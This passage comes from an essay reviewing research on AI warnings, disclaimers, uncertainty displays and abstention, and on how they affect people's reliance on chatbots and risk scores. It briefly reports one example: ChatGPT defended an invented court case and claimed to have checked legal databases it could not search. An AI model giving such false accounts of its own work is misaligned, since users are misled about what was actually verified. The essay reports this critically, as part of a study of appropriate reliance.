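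Expertise seems to offer little protection from anchoring. Besides the study of judges and dice, Vaccaro and Waldo cite a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked people to value a house after giving them a false asking price. The anchoring index was 41% for estate agents and 48% for business students.

The experiments also measured predictions and bail decisions, whereas the court was concerned with sentences. A caution that stopped a judge from lengthening a sentence because of a score would have served the court's purpose even if her predictions were no more accurate. Green and Chen (2020) point out that a score could also improve predictions and still lead to worse decisions, if it made people focus on risk at the expense of everything else that should matter to the decision.

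Field evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges do not simply defer to a risk score. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes economist Alex Albright's study of a change in the state's bail rules. Even before the change, judges saw whether each defendant's risk was rated low, moderate or high. Between March and June 2011, 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those cases. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk ones.

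The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She compared defendants with 13 points, the top of the moderate range, to those with 14, who counted as high risk. Lenient decisions became 50% more common for defendants with 13 points and did not change for those with 14.

Albright thinks the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover". Judges have a reason to be harsh regardless of the score's accuracy, because the public sees when a released defendant commits a violent crime but never learns that a jailed one would have done nothing wrong. A recommendation from the legislature let judges share the blame for a release. A warning about accuracy doesn't give them that cover, and it might even make them harsher if they read that a low score could be wrong and conclude that jail is the safer choice.

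Judges also varied in how closely they followed the recommendation, which widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical risk scores. A warning could have similarly uneven effects if only some judges acted on it, and an average across all judges would not show this.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. In randomly selected cases, a judge received its risk scores and a bail recommendation before deciding whether to release the defendant. The researchers found tentative evidence that the tool made the judge stricter with men it rated as risky and helped avoid needlessly harsh decisions for women. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared the tool's recommendations with the judge's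 decisions, both when the judge had seen the recommendations and when the judge had not. Where the recommendation and the decision differed, the recommendation tended to be harsher.

The Dane County trial shows that a court can run a randomised experiment on real cases, although neither it nor the Kentucky study tested a warning. Wisconsin's courts could not lawfully leave the Loomis cautions out of half their reports, but they could choose half the reports at random and add COMPAS's error rates for defendants with similar scores. They could then compare how closely judges' sentences followed the scores in each group.

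## The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

ChatGPT shows its users a short notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This is shorter than the five cautions a Wisconsin judge receives with a COMPAS score. Other chatbots have similar notices. According to the design-course company Uxcel, such notices stay on screen from the start, whatever the conversation is about, and often appear in small or pale text away from the answers. Tools that only summarise text or correct grammar rarely have one, although they make mistakes too.

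In May 2023, the notice read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The programmer Simon Willison called this clearly inadequate, because ChatGPT would also defend its mistakes. In his example, it claimed to have double-checked an invented court case and found it in legal databases that it could not search. Many chatbots can now search the web, but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites evidence that they still give wrong answers after searching.

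The newer notice drops the list of kinds of error and adds an instruction. The word "important" sensibly directs users to answers where an uncorrected error would seriously harm them, but it does not help them estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong.

Companies also put warnings in their terms of use, where fewer people are likely to see them. TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs* quotes Microsoft's October 2025 terms for its Copilot chatbot, in which the company describes it as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells people not to rely on it for important advice. Microsoft also builds Copilot into PCs, so its customers get conflicting messages, much as Tesla's did.

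### A trial of ChatGPT's own notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested the two-sentence notice on 186 fourth-year medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026). Students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently with the explanation. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

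The paper's title claims more than these results can support. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also took so little of the advice that there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already near its lowest possible level.

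The researchers had also written every case to fit both diagnoses, so changing a diagnosis was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The trial therefore can't be used to distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. The nearest thing to an effect was that warned students who kept their diagnosis were more likely to explain why they disagreed (60% against 51%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

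### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Some chatbots also used to include warnings in their answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 questions that patients commonly search for, three times each. They counted the answers that contained a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

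| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The researchers asked all the questions between February and April 2025, so the years indicate how old the models are, not when they gave the answers. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which put disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. The decline is still clear, since two of the four models from 2025 gave no disclaimers and the other two gave them in about 2% of answers.

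The count of disclaimers excluded advice to see a doctor, although such advice may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot isn't a doctor. Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through programming interfaces, which leave out the notice displayed on a chatbot's website. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested OpenAI's models this way, OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

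Disclaimers on medical images declined too, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It gives an average of 1.05% for the four 2025 models, but its figures for the individual models imply an average of about 10%. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, put disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images.

It is unclear why the disclaimers disappeared. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who thinks that removing them makes people less worried about false medical advice and so increases use. The disclaimers may also have disappeared because the models improved. Image models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models would tend to be more accurate and give fewer disclaimers whatever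 the reason for the decline.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they did not measure how patients respond to one. The old disclaimers were also a poor guide to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could poison someone. Matching disclaimers to the seriousness of the question, which the researchers also recommend, seems more promising than restoring them everywhere.

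### A reminder at the end of each reply

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 people online and gave each one four problems. Two were logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, each with five possible answers. The other two asked participants to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another.

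People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then a leading model, and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong, and gave estimates for the jars that ranged from very low to very high. Participants saw the advice in one of four forms:

- The control group saw plain advice with an explanation.
- The disclaimer group saw the same advice followed by a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
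- The highlighting group saw the same advice with some words in pink or red. These were words to which the model had given a low probability when it produced them.
- The implicit-answer group saw the reasoning without the answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The rates below leave out cases where a person's first answer already agreed with the advice. For the jars, a person counts as relying on the advice if she moved her answer more than halfway towards it.

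| Form of advice | Over-reliance, logic | Under-reliance, logic | Over-reliance, jars | Under-reliance, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer group made fewer errors of both kinds. Their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, was 0.70, compared with 0.26 in the control group. Bo and colleagues use a simpler measure, the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. This ratio was 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.17 without, and no other form of advice raised it significantly.

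General caution can also raise that ratio. If people who follow 66% of good advice and 56% of bad advice cut both by 20 percentage points, the ratio rises from 1.18 to 1.28. The disclaimer group did better than this, since they followed slightly more good advice than the control group, but that increase was not statistically significant and the fall in over-reliance was borderline. The p-value for the ratio was 0.04, which would not be significant after the usual correction for comparing three interventions with a control.

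The disclaimer also did not detectably improve people's final answers. Only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right, so many people who rejected wrong advice went back to their own wrong answers.

With the jars, the disclaimer seemed to make people more cautious in general. They moved less far towards the AI's number, whether or not it was better than their own.

Highlighting reduced over-reliance on the logic questions by 18 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 14, though the rise was not statistically significant. With an accurate system, changes of that size would do more harm than good. If the AI is right 80% of the time and people who reject its wrong advice find the right answer 36% of the time, then by the rule for unequal drops, the fall in following wrong advice would have to be about 11 times as large as the fall in following right advice to break even.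 Highlighting can also mark a word as uncertain because a synonym was about as likely, even when the stated fact is right. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight.

The implicit answer reduced over-reliance in both tasks, but people took much longer with it. In the jar task, many seem to have decided that working out the AI's estimate was not worth the effort.

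People's confidence did not reliably show whether they had relied on the AI appropriately. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice than after they had made the right choice. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because their confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following correct advice. They found the advice less helpful than the control group did, but did not rate it as detectably less accurate.

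### A tutor that often misled its students

An earlier classroom experiment by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, also gave some support to reminders inside the replies. In March and April 2024, they gave students on a Canadian university's database course a tutor based on GPT-4. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. For some of them, the tutor was instructed to end every reply with a warning about its limitations and a request to check its accuracy.

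The tutor handled this question badly. Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, yet they became more confident in their answers. The average fall was 0.05 for students who saw the reminder and 0.14 for those who did not, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Even if the effect is real, it does not show that students became better at telling good advice from bad. When a tutor mostly misleads students, anything that makes them ignore it will improve their marks.

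One sign that the students did more than ignore the tutor is that those who saw the reminder wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22. Bo and colleagues suggest that these students may have been explaining their thinking more carefully. But none of them mentioned the reminder in their comments. Several asked for citations or references to course material, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility.

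### Place, timing and task

In both experiments, the reminder came at the end of the reply, in the chatbot's own voice, so people reached it just before deciding whether to change their answer. A notice below the text box is separate from the reply, and users may no longer see it. They also usually have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's, whereas people in the experiments had just written one down.

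The reminder's place and timing cannot fully explain the results, because people saw the same reminder in the same position under the advice about the jars. The tasks also differed in whether people could act on the reminder by checking the advice. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader who doubts the advice can work through the argument again. The database students could consult lecture slides. A photograph of a jar hides most of the beans, and the researchers had asked participants not to use outside sources, so they had almost no way to check the advice. Kıyak's medical students had a similar problem, because their cases fitted both diagnoses.

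This pattern suggests that a reminder to check helps people who can check and only makes others more cautious. The explanation is tentative because it depends on one result that was barely statistically significant and another that narrowly missed significance. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same questions and reminder but letting only half consult a reliable source.

### Warning fatigue

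People who see the same warning repeatedly tend to stop responding to it, partly through habituation, where they stop noticing a message that never changes. They may also learn from experience that the warning does not predict trouble. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 answers shown with the notice are right.

Ignoring such a notice can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong after someone sees a warning are:

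odds before the warning × P(warning | wrong answer) / P(warning | right answer)

A standing notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it does not change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. It can still correct someone who thought chatbots never made mistakes, but it gives no new information to someone who already knows they do. A warning that appeared with 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would multiply the odds of an error by six each time it appeared.

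Neither experiment on reminders lasted long enough to measure whether people tire of them. The typical participant finished the LSAT and jar problems in under ten minutes, and the students used the tutor for one assignment. Both groups of researchers expect the benefit to wear off. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest varying how the disclaimer appears in the conversation, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. Variation might keep people reading the disclaimer for longer, but only the second change would make it informative.

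### Whether a disclaimer can raise trust

A disclaimer could also backfire if people take it as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) argues this in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a small student study. Fifty-two people gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

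The evidence for the effect consists of comments like this one. Todkar does not report a comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, which would be needed to show that disclaimers create overconfidence. The ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced people are also hard to interpret, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5. The averages for those who had seen one ranged from 3.23 to 3.40, depending on its position. Todkar suggests that people overlooked banners at the top of the AI passages because they were used to such banners, but did not measure whether anyone noticed them.

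It is still plausible that the notice makes people trust a chatbot more, since people often trust a person more for admitting what she does not know. That trust is justified when she admits it only on the questions she can't answer. A notice that appears with every answer is easy for the company to add and is no evidence that the chatbot would admit to a particular mistake.

### Tools for checking an answer

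If a warning helps only when people can check the answer, companies could make checking easier. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information. In one case, the assistant claimed that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The answer was more conversational for some people than for others.

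The researchers also varied the warnings and checking tools that came with the chatbot's answer. Some people had no way to check the answer, and others saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click the button before continuing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

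People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, although this is less of a concern for the group that had to click. The larger limitation is that every answer was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. A good verification tool should also make people more willing to accept correct answers they doubt, which this experiment could not test.

The more conversational style made people trust the false information more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people thinking less about the limitations they associate with machines. The style of an answer can therefore work against a warning shown beside it.

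Most people can already check a chatbot's answers by opening a search engine in another tab. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Yazan and colleagues found both over-reliance and under-reliance. Some people checked every answer and others never checked, depending more on their existing attitudes than on the answer itself. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. As in the health experiment, the chatbot's style mattered, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when its manner was warm.

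A request to check important information will probably do little for people who already check everything, or for people who never check and have presumably seen many such notices. Links to sources may do more because they make checking easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and schools offer. It reports that citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

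### One notice for very different error rates

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. This conclusion is provisional because few of the studies in their review tested such warnings. Those that did include Kıyak's trial and a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in which discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

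A fixed notice would be of limited use even if everyone read it, because the right amount of doubt varies widely from question to question. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues that tested three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, on ten medical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but on the same scenarios they recommended the right course of action, such as whether to seek urgent care, only 56.3% of the time.

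Suppose again that an error wastes an hour and a check catches four errors in five. A check on the condition is then worth about two and a half minutes, and a check on the recommended action is worth 21. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" is equally true of both answers. The company never has to correct such a notice, but users cannot tell from it how much to trust each answer.

Putting an error rate in the notice would not solve this for long. Those three models date from 2024, and their successors will have different error rates. Errors on news can disappear even sooner. Full Fact found that several chatbots corrected false claims about recent events after it published fact checks. A single percentage would have to combine all these cases, so a user asking about this morning's news would have no reason to think it applied to her question.

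Describing where a system fails may work better than a general notice. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such descriptions helped people notice errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three tasks. The review found no experiment that compared how closely people examine answers on different subjects. A company with a medical chatbot could run one by attaching a warning only to advice about what to do next, and recording whether users checked that advice more often while still accepting correct answers.

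## Answers that state their own uncertainty

A chatbot can also put the warning in the answer itself by hedging in words, showing a confidence score, or declining to answer. If it does this mainly when it is likely to be wrong, users know which answers to check. In most of the experiments below, however, researchers attached doubt to answers whether or not the answers were right. These experiments show how people respond to expressed doubt, but not how much a reliable signal would help.

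### Personal and impersonal doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked, and most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

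One group saw the AI's answers with no expression of uncertainty. For two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with one, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
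| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only doubt worded in the first person made a statistically significant difference compared with answers that expressed no doubt. This does not show that the first-person wording is better than the other, because the two groups that saw doubt did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future.

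Kim and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong answers. This analysis was exploratory and covered only four questions of each kind.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-answer group | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% |
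| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Over-reliance fell, but people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that opened with doubt. People without the AI made the same mistakes only 35% of the time. First-person doubt may also have made people warier of the whole system, since the group that saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than the plain-answer group even when the answers expressed no doubt.

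The gain in accuracy depended on the AI being wrong half the time. Within the first-person group, doubt lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had responded in the same way, first-person doubt would have lowered their accuracy on the questions where it appeared by 0.7 points, and impersonal doubt would have lowered it by 6.3 points (author's arithmetic). Randomly placed doubt is a general warning that appears on only some answers, so it has the same drawback as other general warnings when a system is usually right.

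Doubt did prompt some people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet 34% of the time when the AI's answer expressed doubt and 23% of the time when it did not. But people without the AI searched 93% of the time. Even an answer that expressed doubt seems to have led most people to skip a search they would otherwise have made.

When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen it do so thought it had trouble with those particular questions. This was reasonable but wrong, because the researchers had chosen at random which answers would express uncertainty. A few people suspected that the system was protecting its credibility or avoiding liability. A user who believes that has less reason to check an answer that expresses uncertainty.

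### What readers infer from a model's prose

To express doubt about the answers that warrant it, a language model needs some internal measure of how likely it is to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such measures with how confident people were in the answers after reading the models' explanations.

The researchers used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". This avoids the problem that synonyms cause when a system highlights improbable words.

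Steyvers and colleagues then had 301 people estimate the chance that each answer was right. Those who saw the models' usual explanations of the multiple-choice answers overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this second ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

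| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities helped indicate which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to readers. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

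Explicit wording changed readers' confidence, which was highest when an explanation began "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than in the full set of ratings.

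This is the most direct evidence here that informative statements of uncertainty can help, but nobody in the experiment used an assistant that worked this way. People who did might learn that these statements were reliable and take them more seriously. The size of the gap with current models is also uncertain.

Participants would have needed more than a better sense of which answers to doubt to correct the model's mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better.

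### Labels and percentages

A company can also display a system's confidence separately from the text of its answer. Between March and June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues studied such displays through interviews, a survey and an experiment (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026).

All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source the chatbot cited. One woman thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she would not need to. Users who see the same figure could therefore differ in whether they check the answer.

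In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The screenshot had no indicator, source icons, or a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage, or wording combined with source icons. Both confidence levels appeared with right and wrong answers.

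The signs of confidence slightly changed people's first impressions. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants gave answers with signs of high confidence an average of 3.77 and those with signs of low confidence 3.62. They also gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary signs therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

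Plain labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, but no indicator significantly changed trust compared with having none. These comparisons could easily hide real effects, because they average trust across high-confidence indicators, which should raise it, and low-confidence ones, which should lower it.

The differences between indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Indicators could still be useful, because users need them before they know whether the answer is right, when they are deciding whether to check it. Participants in this experiment only rated a screenshot and never had to make that decision, so the results measure trust and perceived accuracy, not reliance.

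Among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. It fell further when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators. But people who saw high confidence probably began with more trust, which may explain part of the larger fall. If developers make an indicator cautious by showing low confidence on many more right answers, users will also have less reason to heed it.

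### When expressed doubt is useful

Expressed doubt helps people rely on a system appropriately only if the doubtful answers are wrong more often than the rest. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 14 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones as uncertain.

A user who checks the 26 flagged answers will find 14 errors, assuming that her checks always succeed. She would find about five if she checked 26 answers at random, so a flag that marked answers at random would not help her choose which ones to check.

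The table also gives the value of checking one answer, assuming, as before, that an uncorrected error wastes an hour and a check catches four errors in five.

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong | Time worth spending on a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, no flag | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 minutes |
| Informative flag: flagged | 26 | 14 | 54% | 26 minutes |
| Informative flag: not flagged | 74 | 6 | 8% | 4 minutes |
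| Uninformative flag: flagged | 26 | about 5 | 20% | 10 minutes |
| Uninformative flag: not flagged | 74 | about 15 | 20% | 10 minutes |

The uninformative flag can do more harm than no flag. If the user assumes unflagged answers are safe, she will accept about 15 errors without checking them, even though unflagged answers are as likely to be wrong as flagged ones. Even the informative flag misses six errors, so an unflagged answer can still need checking when a mistake would be serious.

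The informative flag is also much more useful to someone who can check the answers. Suppose a user rejects every flagged answer. She keeps the 68 right answers without a flag and loses the 12 with one. If she then finds the right answer for half of the 14 flagged answers that were wrong, she has 75 right answers, compared with 80 if she had accepted everything. Rejecting every flagged answer leaves her with more right answers only if she can correct more than 12 of the 14.

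A flag this good is plausible. It would have an AUC of about 0.78 if ties count as half, which is close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured for GPT-4o mini's internal confidence. They deliberately chose questions on which the model's confidence varied widely, so a flag might do worse on the questions users ask.

Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study by Radensky and colleagues that varied how well a music recommender's expressed confidence matched its accuracy. Accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging over-reliance, though people could still reject good recommendations. This supports the condition that expressed confidence should match accuracy, but a bad song recommendation is much less harmful than a wrong dose of medicine.

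### Declining to answer

A system that abstains, or declines to answer, gives users no wrong answer to follow. If the chatbot in the example withheld its 26 flagged answers, 68 of the remaining 74 would be right, or 92%. The user would have to answer the other 26 questions without it, and would need to get more than 12 of them right to have more right answers than someone who accepted all 100 (author's arithmetic). Abstention therefore suits users who know something about the subject or have another source to consult.

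Withholding advice on some decisions can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

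| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial expertise highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant, although the fall among less confident users was not significant by itself. The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their opinion of their own expertise seems to have mattered more than their skill.

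Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-described experts tire of weighing every recommendation against their own judgment. These participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall difference of 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

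Every recommendation in this experiment was sound, so participants could not over-rely on the AI. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would abstain, so its abstentions did not indicate which decisions were difficult. A real system that abstained when its answers were doubtful could give better advice on average, and confident users would then be right to accept more of it. If the system abstained on the wrong questions, accepting more of its advice could lead them to accept more errors.

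### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers influence how often a chatbot hedges through training. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. The February 2025 version includes the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a "guideline" is a default, such as one about tone or style, that a model can depart from when the context implies that the user or developer would want it to. Truthfulness is a firmer default that only an explicit instruction can override. A company that asks for a brisk, confident assistant might therefore get fewer expressions of doubt without having asked for that.

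OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should respond to false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The Model Spec also discourages some needless caveats. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A reply that simply helps with the plan complies, but one that first raises ethical questions about the business does not. This example is about moralising, but needless expressions of doubt can also cause warning fatigue.

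On users' dependence, OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on the site that does not benefit them. This commitment covers what OpenAI trains for, but not when a model should encourage users to check an answer or work something out themselves.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that training them to express calibrated uncertainty may need different techniques from training other behaviours. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to test compliance with 225 parts of the document. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by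 how often the situations in them arise.

These are overall scores, so they do not show how well the models express uncertainty. A grader that reads one reply at a time could not fully measure this, because it can judge whether a particular hedge seems appropriate but not whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong. If a model says "I'm not sure" on 100 questions and is right on 95 of them, each hedge might look reasonable, but the phrase would be a poor guide to which answers need checking.

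OpenAI could measure this by giving each model a large set of questions with known answers, then counting how many right and wrong answers expressed doubt and how many of each did not. Users could work out from these four numbers how much more checking a doubtful answer deserves than a confident one, at least on questions like those in the test.

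## Physicians trained to check AI advice

A user who knows a subject well may spot a chatbot's doubtful answers even if the chatbot doesn't flag them. A physician can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms and test results, and she could learn what to look for from a course on how language models fail. From June to August 2025, the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran a trial to test whether errors in AI advice would still mislead physicians in Pakistan who had taken such a course. The journal NEJM AI later published the trial.

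### Planted errors in three of six cases

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to work through six invented cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wanted, recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

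Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to unmodified recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The errors were subtle, but the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to identify them, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

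For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The best leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9. Each plausible diagnosis, correct finding or good next step earned one point. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), had given the leading diagnosis only two points. With the heavier weighting, the overall score depends largely on the leading diagnosis, so the two rows below are not independent results.

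| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

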